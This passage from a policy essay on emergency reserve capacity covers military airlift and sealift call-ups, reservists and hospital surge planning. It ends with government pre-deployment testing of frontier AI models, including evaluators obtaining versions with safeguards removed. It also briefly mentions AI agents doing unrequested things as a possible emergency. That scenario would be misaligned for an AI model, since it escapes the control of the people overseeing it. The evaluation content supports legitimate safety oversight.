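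Governments also have to choose between buying doses and reserving capacity. A company that has promised a fixed number of doses can fulfil the contract slowly or make other customers wait longer. Glennerster and colleagues prefer contracts for capacity, because these add to what the world can make and leave the factory free to supply other countries once the buyer has enough. They also suggest encouraging manufacturers to make other vaccines with the reserved capacity in the meantime, to check that it works. The contract then has to specify which of those vaccines the factory can stop making in an emergency. During covid, very few factories that made childhood vaccines switched to covid vaccine, and health authorities may have good reason not to allow such a switch.

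## Calling up reserves, aircraft and ships, and testing whether they come

No pandemic has yet tested the vaccine factories that governments now pay to reserve, but the US military has called up commercial airliners three times and regularly calls up reserve cargo ships without warning. The airliners fly for paying customers every day while the ships sit idle, so their records allow a rough comparison of working and idle capacity.

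### How airlines pledge their aircraft

The United States set up the Civil Reserve Air Fleet in the early 1950s, after its military lost time arranging contracts with airlines at the start of the Korean War. Airlines pledge aircraft and crews but keep using them for ordinary flights. When the military calls up an aircraft, it decides where the plane goes and what it carries, while the airline still operates and maintains it.

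GAO's *Military Readiness* (2002) explains that airlines that pledge aircraft gain the right to bid for the military's peacetime charter business, which is closed to other airlines. They receive no payment for the pledge itself. Each pledged aircraft earns points for its capacity and speed, and an airline's points determine how much of the business it can bid for. That business was worth $1.28 billion in 2002, up from $572 million the year before, mainly because of the war in Afghanistan.

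The military can call up the fleet in three stages. Each one includes the aircraft from the stage before.

| Stage | Intended for | Aircraft pledged in October 2002 | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A regional crisis | 78 | 24 hours |
| II | A major war without full national mobilisation | 291 | 24 hours |
| III | Several wars or national mobilisation | 927 | 48 hours |

Calling up aircraft in stages limits the harm to the airlines' ordinary business. *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm* (Chenoweth, 1993) reports that the first stage takes only a handful of aircraft from any one airline, while the third would significantly disrupt the airlines' operations.

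Airlines must have at least four crews for each pledged aircraft. They may not count pilots who also serve in the National Guard or the military reserves, because the armed forces might call up the same person for both jobs.

In 2002, airlines had pledged nearly twice the cargo capacity and twice the passenger capacity that military planners wanted for a major war. But the airlines that had pledged the most did not get the most peacetime business. The military preferred Boeing 747s, which take its standard pallets without repacking, and used them for 94 percent of the peacetime cargo missions that GAO examined. One airline with more than 100 smaller wide-body aircraft held 41 percent of the cargo points and received about 4 percent of the business. Another, with ten 747s, held 7 percent of the points and flew 37 percent of the business. Some of the airlines that lost out told GAO they might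 reduce their pledges or leave.

The smaller planes might also have been cheaper. A round trip from Delaware to Germany cost about $200,000 in a 747 and $167,000 in a DC-10, which could carry 75 tons. More than 40 percent of the 747 missions carried less than 56 tons. GAO could not tell whether those loads would have fit in a smaller plane, because the military had not recorded their volume.

By August 2021, the fleet had 450 aircraft at 24 airlines, according to the pilots' union ALPA. That was about half as many aircraft as in 2002. The military's requirements had also changed, so the drop does not prove a shortage.

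### Three call-ups

| | 1990–91 | 2003 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Gulf War | Invasion of Iraq | Evacuation of Afghanistan |
| Stages | I, then II | I | I |
| Aircraft called up | 38, then up to 116 | 47 | 18 |
| Duration | Nine months | Four months | Three weeks |

During the Gulf War, commercial aircraft carried more than 60 percent of the troops and 25 percent of the cargo that the United States moved by air to and from the region. Their 5,460 missions cost $1.4 billion and moved 230,000 tons of cargo as well as 726,000 people, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 17, 1990*. *Review of Strategic Mobility Programs*, a study by the consultancy LMI, found that the airlines responded promptly to both stages of the call-up.

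Flying went well, since airlines do it every day, but they had problems with things they had not prepared for in ordinary business, and insurance was the worst. Some commercial insurers cancelled their policies as soon as the military called up the aircraft. Government insurance was supposed to fill the gap, but it did not cover flights between US airports, where aircraft often stopped for fuel or more troops. Officials also initially asked airlines for up to three commercial quotes for each mission and each aircraft. Chenoweth reports that several airlines blamed these problems for their reluctance to volunteer more planes before the call-up.

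Some airlines had little experience with hazardous cargo, and few airports would accept it. Ground crews sometimes built pallets of the wrong shape because they did not know which aircraft was coming. The stages were also too rigid. Aircraft for evacuating the wounded belonged only to Stage III, so the military could not call them up without a much larger mobilisation. It later moved them to Stage II.

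The military also had to compete with the airlines' regular customers for aircraft. When it asked airlines in late 1990 about calling up more cargo planes, the airlines wanted it to wait until after the Christmas season. Some of the officials Chenoweth interviewed believed that lobbying had prevented a December call-up. The military said it had not needed the extra planes until January. It called up Stage II on 17 January 1991, minutes after the air war began, and gave no warning that day.

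In 2003, the military needed to call up only passenger aircraft. Gilmore's *DOD activates commercial airlift reserves* (2003) reported that it called up 47 and left 31 cargo planes in reserve. Enough cargo airlines had volunteered, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Squeeze on Air Mobility*, and the passenger planes freed military aircraft to carry large equipment. The U.S. Air Force's *Reserve air fleet call-up ending* (2003) announced the release of the aircraft that June, because volunteers could again meet the demand.

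The 2021 call-up was small and fast. Military aircraft flew evacuees from Kabul to bases in Europe and the Middle East, and airliners took many of them on to the United States. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The DoD's Use of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (2022) reports that six airlines received the order on 22 August, two days after a warning, and all confirmed within an hour that they could take part. The called-up aircraft carried more than 25,000 people in 18 days.

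The military soon released two of the 18 aircraft, which belonged to Hawaiian Airlines, because the airline had no operations set up in the region. An official told the Inspector General that airlines without experience of military charters found the change harder. Routine work for the military therefore seems to have helped, although the evidence is a few officials' impressions rather than measurements.

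Most of the trouble in 2021 was on the government's side. Planners did not know how many evacuees there were or where they needed to go. State Department charter flights arrived at crowded bases without the controllers' knowledge. The military's passenger database could not exchange data with the system meant for evacuations, so staff wrote some passenger lists by hand and emailed them to the next base. The Inspector General judged the operation a success, but *TRANSCOM Officer Previews Evacuation Lessons Learned, After-Action Report Is Next* (Mahshie, 2021) reported that the operations director of US Transportation Command, which runs military transport, was not satisfied with how its processes had scaled up. The command visited each airline every two years and rehearsed a call-up, but the exercises had covered moving troops, not refugees.

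Volunteers supplied much of the capacity in all of these operations. In 2021, they carried more than 29,000 evacuees to the United States, more than the called-up aircraft did, though over a longer period. In 2002, the war in Afghanistan required about as much airlift as a Stage I call-up would have provided, and the military got all of it from volunteers. The power to call up aircraft is still useful in such cases, because airlines know it may be used if too few volunteer.

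### The cargo ships of September 2019

The Ready Reserve Force is a fleet of government-owned cargo ships that the Maritime Administration, part of the Transportation Department, keeps in port. A ship typically has about ten crew members on board to maintain it. When a ship is called up, the private company that manages it must find the rest of the crew and have the ship ready to sail within five days.

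The military has tested such ships without notice since 1994, usually a few at a time. In 2019 the Ready Reserve Force had 46 ships, according to DVIDS, the military's news service, and the navy's Military Sealift Command had another 15. That September, Transportation Command called up 33 of these 61 ships.

The Maritime Executive's *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (2019) reports that 27 of the 33 ships activated were ready for sea within five days, or 82 percent against a target of 80 percent. The figure would be much lower if it included the ships that the military could not have used. Only 39 of the fleet's 61 ships were ready for a mission when the exercise began, according to Inside Defense. Some of the ships that sailed had faults at sea.

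gCaptain's *Turbo Activation 19-Plus* explains how Transportation Command combined the results:

share of fleet that works = share ready for a mission × share ready to sail on time × share that performs at sea

With the 2019 results, this is 0.639 × 0.818 × 0.778, or 40.7 percent, against a goal of 85 percent. A planner who needed all 61 ships could have expected about 25 to do the job. The calculation assumes that ships left in port would have performed as well as those that sailed.

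Many of the faults were mechanical. None of the navy's large vehicle carriers completed a required full-speed run. One reached only 18 knots because bolts holding a turbocharger had sheared, and another reached 16.4 knots before its engine cooling water became too hot. On a third, two of the main engines could not share the load properly, which put its ability to cross an ocean in doubt. The Ready Reserve Force ships averaged more than 40 years old, and some still had steam engines that few working sailors knew how to run.

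The exercise put less pressure on the supply of sailors than a war would, because an exercise that lasts a few days needs only one crew per ship, while a long war also needs relief crews. The Maritime Administration had estimated that the country was about 1,800 qualified sailors short of the number needed to keep the whole fleet at sea for more than six months.

Transportation Command reported that the test "validated known concerns" and strengthened the case for newer ships. In 2022, the Maritime Administration bought two used commercial vehicle carriers to begin replacing the oldest vessels. The test can't fully explain the purchase, since Congress had approved buying used ships before the test. Another large exercise took place in 2021. gCaptain's *Turbo Activation Ready Set Sealift* lists 15 ships that sailed and one that did not, and notes that the ships again carried no cargo and that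 the exercise did not seriously test the supply of crews.

### Paying for ships that already have work

The United States also pays for access to ships in commercial service. Under the Maritime Security Program, which Congress created in 1996, the owners of up to 60 ships are paid yearly to keep them under the US flag with American crews. In 2019, the payment was $5 million a ship, or $300 million in all. The owners carry ordinary cargo and keep the income. In return for the payment, they must provide ships to the military in an emergency, along with the terminals, containers and trucks that they use every day.

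This arrangement combines paid standby with routine use. The payment covers part of the extra cost of an American crew, which a shipping company would otherwise avoid by registering the ship abroad. Since customers pay for most of the ship, the government gets a modern vessel for much less than it would cost to buy and run one.

Ships in the programme carried large amounts of military cargo to Iraq and Afghanistan under ordinary contracts. This is good evidence that they can do the work, but weaker evidence of how an emergency call-up would go, because the owners agreed to those voyages and had time to plan them. The government has not had to force owners to hand over ships that were full of other customers' goods.

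The programme also supports the idle fleet, because sailors need regular jobs to keep their licences and skills, and the government counts on some of them to crew the idle ships. But in a war, the working ships would need their crews too. Counting the same sailor for both fleets is the mistake that the rule on airline pilots prevents.

### How far the comparison goes

All six airlines confirmed within an hour in 2021, while six of the 33 ships missed a five-day deadline in 2019. It would be easy to conclude that daily use made the difference, but too many other things differed as well:

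- The airlines had two days' warning and the ships had none.
- The military called up about 4 percent of the pledged aircraft, but more than half of the ships.
- The airlines' quick reply was only a promise to fly. The ships had to start their engines and leave port.
- The ships were decades older than most airliners, and a newer idle fleet might have done much better.
- An airliner carries passengers in an emergency much as it does on any other day. A laid-up ship has to find most of its crew and restart machinery that has been cold for months.

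The government also did not choose its idle ships at random. Ordinary shippers have little use for vehicle carriers that can take tanks, so many of these ships would struggle to find commercial work. As with anthrax antitoxin, the capacity that the government most needs may have no routine use.

A fairer test would take working and laid-up ships of similar age and type, call up the same share of each group on the same day, and record how long each ship took to load and deliver a cargo. Until someone does that, the two records support only the conclusion that airlines reliably provided a small part of their capacity for work close to their normal business, and that an old idle fleet had far fewer usable ships than its official size suggested.

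### Reservists with civilian jobs

Military reservists serve part-time and hold regular jobs, usually with an employer other than the military. Most American reservists train one weekend a month and two weeks a year. During the Cold War, the government kept them mainly for a major war.

The Gulf War showed the limits of that arrangement for combat units. The army called up the 48th Infantry Brigade of the Georgia National Guard on 30 November 1990 and declared it ready on 28 February 1991, the day the fighting stopped. Many reserve transport and medical units went to the Gulf much sooner. A surgeon or truck driver may do similar work in civilian life, but civilian jobs give no practice in moving a brigade of tanks.

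After the attacks of September 2001, the military began to use reservists continually. In 2005, they made up roughly 40 percent of US troops in Iraq. In 2007, the Defense Department limited each call-up to one year and set a goal of five years at home afterwards. The next year, it made continual use of the reserves a formal policy.

If each reservist serves one year in six, as the five-year goal implies, keeping 50,000 on duty requires a pool of 300,000. The other 250,000 are the margin for an emergency, but some will have just returned from a tour and others will be new recruits.

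Continual use gave reservists experience of real operations and the army a reason to buy them better equipment. National Guard combat brigades that might have stayed at home in an earlier war served in Iraq. It is harder to say how much faster they could have responded to an unexpected war. The army still trained them for months after each call-up and often assigned them to guard convoys and bases, which did little to prepare them for a large battle. It also filled gaps in departing units with people and equipment from units at home, leaving those less ready.

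Recruitment suffered first. In 2005, the Army National Guard found only about 80 percent of the recruits it wanted, though numbers recovered within a few years after it hired more recruiters and paid larger bonuses. Existing members left at lower rates than many commanders had feared. The bonuses are part of the cost of using a reserve continually, and an estimate based on the cost of part-time training would leave them out.

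Employers also bear part of the cost. US law requires them to take reservists back after a call-up, but generally does not compensate them for the disruption. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2005 that only about 6 percent of business establishments employed reservists. The total cost to the economy was therefore small, but a small firm could suffer severely if its only engineer was called up.

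The National Guard also responds to disasters at home. When Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, Louisiana and Mississippi each had a combat brigade of their National Guard in Iraq. About 50,000 Guard members eventually joined the response, most from other states, so the country had enough people. But some of the members who knew the area were in Iraq, and help from farther away took longer to arrive. Many reservists also work as police officers, firefighters or nurses, so calling them up can take staff from local services needed in a disaster.

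### A procedure for unannounced activation

The military's experience suggests testing other kinds of emergency capacity, such as a vaccine plant or a public laboratory, by activating them without warning. This measures what they deliver, which an announced drill of the staff's skills cannot fully do.

1. Define the output in advance. For a laboratory this might be correct results sent to doctors, and for a vaccine plant, vials that have passed quality control. The contract should state the quantity and the deadline.
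2. Have an outside body choose the date and the sites at random. The draw must include sites under repair, because an emergency will not wait for them.
3. Send the order through the channel that officials would use in a real emergency, and start the clock when it goes out, not when somebody acknowledges it.
4. Require real output, and keep the test going long enough for a second shift to take over and for the first supplies to run out.
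5. Record when each site delivers, and divide what arrives by the deadline by what the contract promised.
6. Publish the result within a fixed period, including the sites that failed. If the details would help an enemy, the government can publish totals and give the rest to an independent auditor.
7. Reduce the owner's payment if the site falls short, and test it again after repairs.

The penalty has to be large enough to matter. Suppose an owner can save *C* a year by neglecting the emergency capacity. If the chance of a test in any year is *q*, and neglect raises the chance of failing it by *r*, then staying ready is cheaper for the owner only if the penalty *F* satisfies:

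*F* > *C* / (*q* × *r*)

If neglect saves $2 million a year, tests come once every four years on average, and neglect raises the chance of failing a test by 50 percentage points, the penalty for failure must exceed $16 million to deter neglect. A government that can't impose such a large penalty could test more often. With a test every year, the penalty would only have to exceed $4 million.

One test also gives only a rough estimate. Even if each ship in 2019 had only a 75 percent chance of being ready on time, a call-up of 33 would still produce 27 or more ready ships about a quarter of the time. The result therefore could not reliably show whether the fleet met an 80 percent standard. Several years of results would give a better answer if the government kept the definitions the same.

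Testing working capacity is more disruptive than testing idle capacity. Calling up an airliner may strand a few hundred passengers, whereas a laid-up ship has no customers to lose. This is probably why the military rehearses call-ups with airlines in tabletop exercises but sends ships to sea. A government can limit the disruption by testing a few units at a time, and it can pay for the routine work they miss. It should budget for those payments from the start, or officials will be tempted to cancel the test.

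### Passing the test without being ready

A good result can hide poor readiness in several ways:

- Organisers leave out units that are already broken. In 2019, 82 percent of the ships called up were ready on time, but the figure for the whole fleet falls to 52 percent after allowing for those unfit for a mission.
- The test stops before the difficult part. Empty ships prove nothing about the cranes, dock workers and railways needed to load them.
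- Units lend each other people and parts. Ten laboratories can each pass with the same three specialists if the tests fall in different months.
- A promise counts as delivery. Hawaiian Airlines met the deadline for responding in 2021, but the military could not use its planes.
- Volunteers make up the shortfall. Seven airlines that the military had not called up helped fly the missions of those it had, which was good for the evacuees but makes it harder to tell what the called-up airlines could have done alone.
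- Staff learn the date. A supplier may notice an unusual fuel order, or managers may realise that the test always comes in September, before the budget year ends.
- Officials choose the standard afterwards. The 27 ships that were ready on time met a target of 80 percent, but would have missed the 85 percent goal that gCaptain applied to the early results.

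## When routine work displaces or distorts the emergency role

An activation test can show that capacity is not ready without showing why. When the capacity has everyday users, the work it does for them may be the reason. This can happen in four ways:

- **Saturation:** routine demand grows until it fills the margin.
- **Correlated demand:** the emergency also increases routine demand, or takes away staff whom planners were counting on, so the margin on paper disappears.
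- **Drift:** equipment, hiring and performance targets gradually come to suit the everyday customer instead of the emergency.
- **Reluctance to convert:** managers put off the switch to emergency work because stopping routine work harms identifiable people immediately.

### Saturation

The simplest model of a queue shows how quickly delays grow as the margin shrinks. Suppose one doctor treats one patient at a time and is busy for a fraction *u* of the working day, which is the doctor's utilisation. A patient's average wait, measured in average treatment times, is:

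wait = *u* / (1 − *u*)

The last column of the table shows the wait if an emergency brings 10 percent more patients.

| Utilisation | Average wait, in treatment times | With 10 percent more patients |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 85 percent | 5.7 | 14.4 |
| 95 percent | 19 | Grows without limit |

If treatment takes 30 minutes, patients wait 70 minutes when the doctor is busy 70 percent of the time, and nine and a half hours when the doctor is busy 95 percent of the time. At 95 percent, the doctor cannot keep up with 10 percent more patients, so the queue lengthens every day.

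The model assumes that patients arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that treatment times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that the doctor sees patients in order of arrival, that nobody leaves before being treated, and that the queue has run long enough for the average wait to stabilize. If every treatment took the same time, waits would be half as long. Having several doctors share one queue would also shorten waits. An epidemic lengthens them because patients arrive in clusters.

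A hospital has many beds, so it can run closer to capacity than a single doctor can. *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers* uses a related formula to calculate the share of arriving patients who find every bed taken. In a unit of 200 beds, the share is about 0.1 percent at 83 percent average occupancy, 1 percent at 90 and 3 percent at 93. In a unit of 20 beds, the share reaches 1 percent at only about 60 percent occupancy. The common advice to keep hospitals below 85 percent occupancy is therefore too lax for a small intensive care unit and may be too strict for a very large pool of beds.

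Evidence on the harm from full hospitals is mixed. *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices* cites reports that deaths begin to rise above 92.5 percent occupancy, especially among the most severely ill. *The probability of readmission within 30 days of hospital discharge* found that patients discharged from a fuller hospital were more likely to be readmitted within a month. But *Likelihood of admission to hospital from the emergency department* found no sign that two Swedish hospitals admitted a smaller share of their emergency patients when the hospitals were full.

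Covid put much more pressure on hospitals than an ordinary busy winter. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) reports that British hospitals entered the pandemic with few beds, high occupancy and many staff vacancies, and concludes that the health service came close to collapse. Some of the apparent spare capacity was only unfunded space. The Queen Elizabeth Hospital in Birmingham had room for 100 intensive care beds but funding for 67, Professor Simon Ball told the Inquiry (2024). The BBC reported that during the pandemic, intensive care nurses who normally looked after one patient had four, five or even six.

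Adding capacity does not necessarily restore the margin for emergencies. In *Solutions for improved hospital-wide patient flows*, hospital managers said that utilisation soon returned to its old level after beds and staff were added. A planner can spot saturation early by counting free staffed beds on the busiest days of the year. An annual average hides the winter peak, and the traditional midnight count misses the busiest part of the day.

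The remedy is a limit on routine work that managers cannot waive just because there is a waiting list. Cutting utilisation from 95 to 85 percent without turning anyone away takes about 12 percent more capacity, and cutting it to 70 percent takes 36 percent more. Hospital operations managers in Singapore considered a 30 percent reserve of nurses ideal, according to *Mapping infectious disease hospital surge threats to lessons learnt in Singapore*. If that means employing 130 nurses for work that needs 100, routine work would take 77 percent of their time.

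A cheaper option is to fill some of the margin with work that can wait, though this works only if someone is willing to postpone that work when the capacity is needed. Swedish guidelines set a target of 85 percent occupancy for unplanned care but 95 percent for planned care, which a hospital can schedule and, if necessary, postpone.

### Correlated demand

Spare capacity is useful only if it is still available when the emergency begins. Suppose a hospital employs 1,000 nurses and needs 850 on an ordinary day, leaving a margin of 150. In an epidemic, 80 nurses fall ill, the army calls up 40 who are reservists, and routine demand rises by 5 percent. The hospital now has 880 nurses but needs about 893 for routine work, so it is short-staffed before it treats any epidemic patients.

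These numbers are invented, but American planners faced the same problem in 2020. The National Disaster Medical System, a federal programme, sends doctors and nurses to emergencies. According to GAO, its members generally have other jobs outside the federal government. The American Hospital Association's *HHS should improve National Disaster Medical System workforce planning* (2020) explains that the health department had set a target of 6,290 responders without considering whether they could handle a nationwide emergency or several emergencies at once. The programme had only 3,667 responders in December 2019, just before the pandemic, HSToday reported, and it had already run short during the 2017 hurricanes. A nurse from Ohio can help after a hurricane in Florida without leaving Ohio's hospitals in crisis, but in a pandemic hospitals in both states need her at the same time.

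The military had the same difficulty in March 2020, when defence secretary Mark Esper said that many military doctors and nurses were reservists who might already be treating covid patients in their own communities. Michigan Public reported that he did not want to be "robbing Peter to pay Paul". According to Task & Purpose, when the army asked retired medics to return, it also asked whether they worked in a civilian hospital. It was sensible to ask, but it would have been better to have this information before the pandemic.

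Britain had gone without such a count for years. In 2002, a defence minister told Parliament that his ministry had no record of how many health service staff were liable to call-up, because reservists did not usually have to report their civilian jobs (Hansard, 2002). The following year, the government called up medical reservists for the Iraq war, and a health minister said the effect on the health service was minimal, crediting good planning (Hansard, 2003). He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the war did not fill British hospitals with extra civilian patients, so military and civilian demands on the same staff were largely independent.

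In a larger war, however, casualties would come home to the hospitals that had lost staff. The head of the armed forces has told MPs that Britain has no complete plan for mobilising the health service in such a war, according to the UK Defence Journal.

Several organisations may also be counting on the same person in an emergency. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* describes exercises in which American health workers realised that their plans probably double-counted nurses and security officers who worked at more than one institution. One participant said they had pop-up tents and beds but "we just don't have pop-up people to staff them". Emergency managers can be overcommitted too. Government Executive (2020) reported that Craig Fugate, a former head of the federal disaster agency FEMA, worried that the staff working non-stop on covid would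 also have to coordinate the response to a large disaster.

The early sign is the number of people who appear on more than one list or whose employer would be busy in the same emergency. A planner can find this number by comparing the lists, if the lists are accurate. GAO found that some leaders of the Medical Reserve Corps, a network of local volunteer units, had not updated their volunteer counts as required.

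The remedy is a single register that assigns each person to one emergency job, similar to the rule that stops airlines from counting pilots who are military reservists. It takes staff time every year and requires employers to share personal data. The workforce it counts will also be smaller than it appeared from the separate lists, so the government will have to recruit more people or promise less.

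### Drift

American military hospitals treat service members, their families and retirees, partly to keep surgeons in practice for war. But these patients rarely have injuries like those from combat, and pregnancy and childbirth are among the most common reasons for admission.

The military measures surgeons' readiness with a points system that credits them for operations requiring the knowledge and skills they would need on deployment. *Practice patterns of hepatobiliary surgery within the military* cites research by Dalton and colleagues, who found that the number of such operations at military hospitals fell by 25 percent between 2015 and 2019. As a result, fewer general surgeons met the readiness threshold. The paper also cites a study that found military hospitals increasingly sent patients who needed relevant operations to civilian specialists from 2005 to 2019.

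*Changes in Surgical Volume in Military Medical Treatment Facilities* attributes the decline in surgical volume partly to a new electronic records system and partly to the loss of retirees old enough for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65. Older patients tend to need more major surgery, so losing them may have deprived surgeons of some of their most useful practice. By 2023, more than 91 percent of health care visits by families and retirees took place outside military hospitals, according to *Absolute and Relative Morbidity Burdens Attributable to Various Illnesses and Injuries* (2024).

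These changes could all have happened without anyone deciding to make surgeons less ready for war. Sending a patient to a specialist who performs an operation every week may well be best for the patient. The studies cover only the operations that surgeons performed, so they are not evidence of drift in hiring or equipment. Flu vaccine production is a better example for equipment, because the seasonal market has preserved an egg-based process that is too slow for a pandemic.

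A measure like the surgeons' points gives the best early sign of drift. A planner can list the emergency tasks and record each year how often staff perform them in routine work. If the number falls while the organisation still meets its everyday targets, its routine work is becoming less useful as preparation for emergencies.

One remedy is to place military surgeons in civilian trauma centres, where they treat gunshot and car crash victims. The military has to pay them while they treat other hospitals' patients, and the trauma centres will lose them in a war. For equipment, the government can require features needed only in an emergency and pay the extra cost. It also has to include emergency tasks in job descriptions and performance targets, which will make the organisation look somewhat less efficient at its everyday work.

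### Reluctance to convert

In March 2020, American officials and medical societies recommended postponing non-urgent operations to save beds and protective equipment for covid patients. *Trends in US Surgical Procedures and Health Care System Response* (Mattingly, Rose and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect using insurance claims for 13 million operations. Over the next seven weeks, there were 48 percent fewer operations than in the same weeks of 2019. Cataract operations fell by almost 90 percent, while caesarean sections barely changed.

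The following winter, the peak national infection rate was eight times as high, but hospitals performed about as many operations as before the pandemic. By then the decision was mostly up to individual hospitals, and a state's surgery volume was no longer significantly related to its infection rate.

| | March to May 2020 | October 2020 to January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak weekly infections per 100,000 people | 66 | 532 |
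| All operations, compared with a year or so earlier | −48% | −3%, not statistically significant |
| Knee replacements | −87% | −14% |
| Caesarean sections | −2%, not significant | −5%, not significant |

*Impact of COVID-19 on elective, emergency and oncological surgery* reports that planned surgery at a university hospital fell by 89 percent in the first wave but by only 2 percent in the second, when more covid patients needed intensive care. *Variation in Use of Surgical Care During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found a less complete recovery in the United States, where planned surgery was still 13 percent below normal in December 2020.

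This pattern is consistent with reluctance to convert but does not prove it. Mattingly and colleagues suggest that hospitals had learned to operate safely during the pandemic. Hospitals could test patients for covid by the winter, and they knew that day surgery would not take up beds. Mattingly and colleagues also think the income hospitals lose by cancelling operations was probably a factor, but they did not study it. The first shutdown may have been too broad, since cancelling a cataract operation saves masks but seldom frees a hospital bed.

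There were good reasons to be reluctant to cancel routine care. In England and Wales, planned surgery fell by 38.6 percent in 2020 and hospitals cancelled more than 1.5 million operations, according to *Optimizing Surgical Care Amidst COVID-19*. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that some patients waited so long for diagnosis and treatment that their conditions became untreatable. *Prioritizing Elective Surgery During the COVID-19 Pandemic Has Caused Age-Related Inequality* reports that surgery on children at three Finnish hospitals was 15 percent below normal for the year, whereas older patients caught up on many of their operations after the first wave.

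A manager who cancels an operation knows which patient is affected, but the people who will need the bed in three weeks have not yet fallen ill. Stopping routine work is worthwhile when the chance of an emergency is greater than *H*/*B*, where *H* is the harm from stopping and *B* is the harm this would prevent if the emergency came. Suppose a month without planned surgery would cause 20 deaths, but would prevent 200 if a wave came. The hospital should stop once the chance of a wave passes 10 percent, even though the wave might then fail to come up to nine times out of ten. Few managers would want to defend that record to the patients whose operations they had cancelled.

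Late decisions in ordinary crises are an early sign that routine work is getting in the way of the emergency role. A planner can check how full a hospital was when it began to postpone operations last winter, and compare that with the level set in its plan for doing so. Having no written list of routine work to stop is a worse sign. The flu vaccine industry still has no settled rule for when to abandon seasonal production.

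The remedy is to agree in advance on what will trigger a pause in routine work, and to rank that work by how much harm a delay would do and how much emergency capacity it would free. Managers can then pause it in stages. The government also has to pay for clearing the backlog afterwards, and some patients will wait because of an emergency that never comes. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* recommends published plans for expanding hospital capacity, including how to redeploy and train staff. Governments would test these plans in exercises and review them every three years.

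### The case for a dedicated reserve

All four problems arise because the same capacity is used for both routine and emergency work. A reserve kept only for emergencies has no routine patients to fill its beds or to suffer when an emergency begins. Planners can choose its staff and equipment solely for emergencies, and its staff don't also work in a hospital that will need them when one occurs.

During Ireland's 2022 mpox outbreak, investigators wanted to run a study to guide vaccination, but the teams involved were already working at or beyond capacity, partly because of other health emergencies that year. They could not hire more staff quickly enough to help. *Timely evidence generation in epidemic response* concludes that such investigations need dedicated staff and a way to bring in more people without weakening the rest of the response.

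The argument against dedicated reserves is that they decay and lose their funding. California's mobile hospitals never treated a patient and lost their budget within five years, and far fewer of America's idle cargo ships were usable in 2019 than the fleet list suggested. A dedicated reserve can also be ready for the wrong emergency. When covid arrived, Esper said that the military's medical capabilities were designed for trauma and might lack the separate spaces needed for infectious patients, Inside Defense reported. The navy therefore prepared its two hospital ships to take patients who did not have covid.

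Neither side has a direct comparison of dedicated and working reserves in the same emergency to support it. The choice depends on the task.

| | Favours a dedicated reserve | Favours a working reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Minutes or hours | Days or weeks |
| Routine demand in the emergency | Rises, or cannot safely stop | Falls, or can wait |
| Similar everyday work | None | Plenty |
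| Decay without use | Slow, as with masks | Fast, as with diagnostic skill |
| Amount needed | Small | Too much to leave idle |
| Funding | Protected by a law or levy | Exposed to annual cuts |

Fire brigades meet several of the conditions for a dedicated reserve. Crews spend much of their time waiting because they must be free to respond to a house fire immediately. Small fires are common enough to keep them in practice and to remind voters why the crews are needed. Pandemics are harder to classify. Hospitals cannot stop all their routine work during one, which favours a dedicated reserve, but they need far too many skilled nurses to keep them all idle between pandemics.

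### A protected core with a working reserve

A government can combine routine work with emergency readiness by keeping a small core of people for emergencies and a much larger group who normally do other work. The core starts the response while the others hand over their routine jobs. *Building systems for preparedness* finds that several countries already have parts of such a system, including rapid response teams, rosters and trained emergency staff.

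The size of the core depends mainly on how long the working reserve takes to convert from routine to emergency work. Suppose an outbreak needs 20 investigators on the first day and 20 more each day after that, up to 200. If the reserve can arrive on the fourth day, the core needs 60 people to cover the first three. If handing over routine work takes a full week, the core needs 140. Each day cut from conversion therefore saves 20 full-time posts, which could justify spending a good deal on training substitutes and rehearsing the handover.

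The core also needs useful work between emergencies. It can maintain the register of staff, run unannounced tests and train the working reserve. Staff could join it from routine jobs for six months at a time, so that they keep their everyday skills and more people learn the emergency work. The government would have to fill their routine jobs while they were away.

Another option is to keep equipment in reserve while the staff who would use it do routine work. A hospital can leave some intensive care beds empty, as in Birmingham, and train nurses from other wards to help run them. Storing a bed and a ventilator costs much less than employing the nurses needed to staff them around the clock. But the nurses need regular practice in intensive care, and the hospital has to decide which of their usual wards to close or run with fewer staff when they are called away.

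Managers with a backlog to clear will want to borrow staff from any protected core. Even small loans, if repeated every winter, make the core part of the routine workforce. The government can allow loans on condition that everyone returns within a day of a call, and test this by occasionally recalling them without warning. A separate budget for the core would make borrowing easier to detect, but it would also make the core easier to find when a treasury is looking for savings.

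## Routine model testing as preparation for AI emergencies

Some governments now employ specialists who test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They focus on frontier models, which are among the most capable at the time. Much of the work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it.

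A government would need the same specialists in an AI emergency. For example, criminals might use a newly released model to attack hospitals, or AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) might start doing things nobody asked for. Few other government staff would know how to find out what the model can do and whether a proposed fix works.

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is one of the largest of these bodies. Its US counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

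### How a pre-deployment test works

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes the British procedure. Some details have probably changed since, but a test goes roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluators agree on access. They settle which versions of the model the evaluators will get, for how long, and who may see the results. The institute gives each company and each test a code name, and limits information to named lists of staff.
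2. The evaluators write a threat model, which traces a path from an ability to a real harm, such as from writing certain code to attacking a power grid. It tells them which abilities to measure, and whether to question the model as a novice would or as an expert would.
3. They prepare a suite of tasks. Some are sets of questions. Others are longer exercises, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a target computer. They also give the tasks to people or to older models, so that they have something to compare the results with.
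4. The developer supplies versions with reduced safeguards. A model that refuses to answer a question may still know the answer, so the evaluators ask for a version that refuses nothing and for permission to switch off the filters around it. They can then measure the ability and the protection separately.
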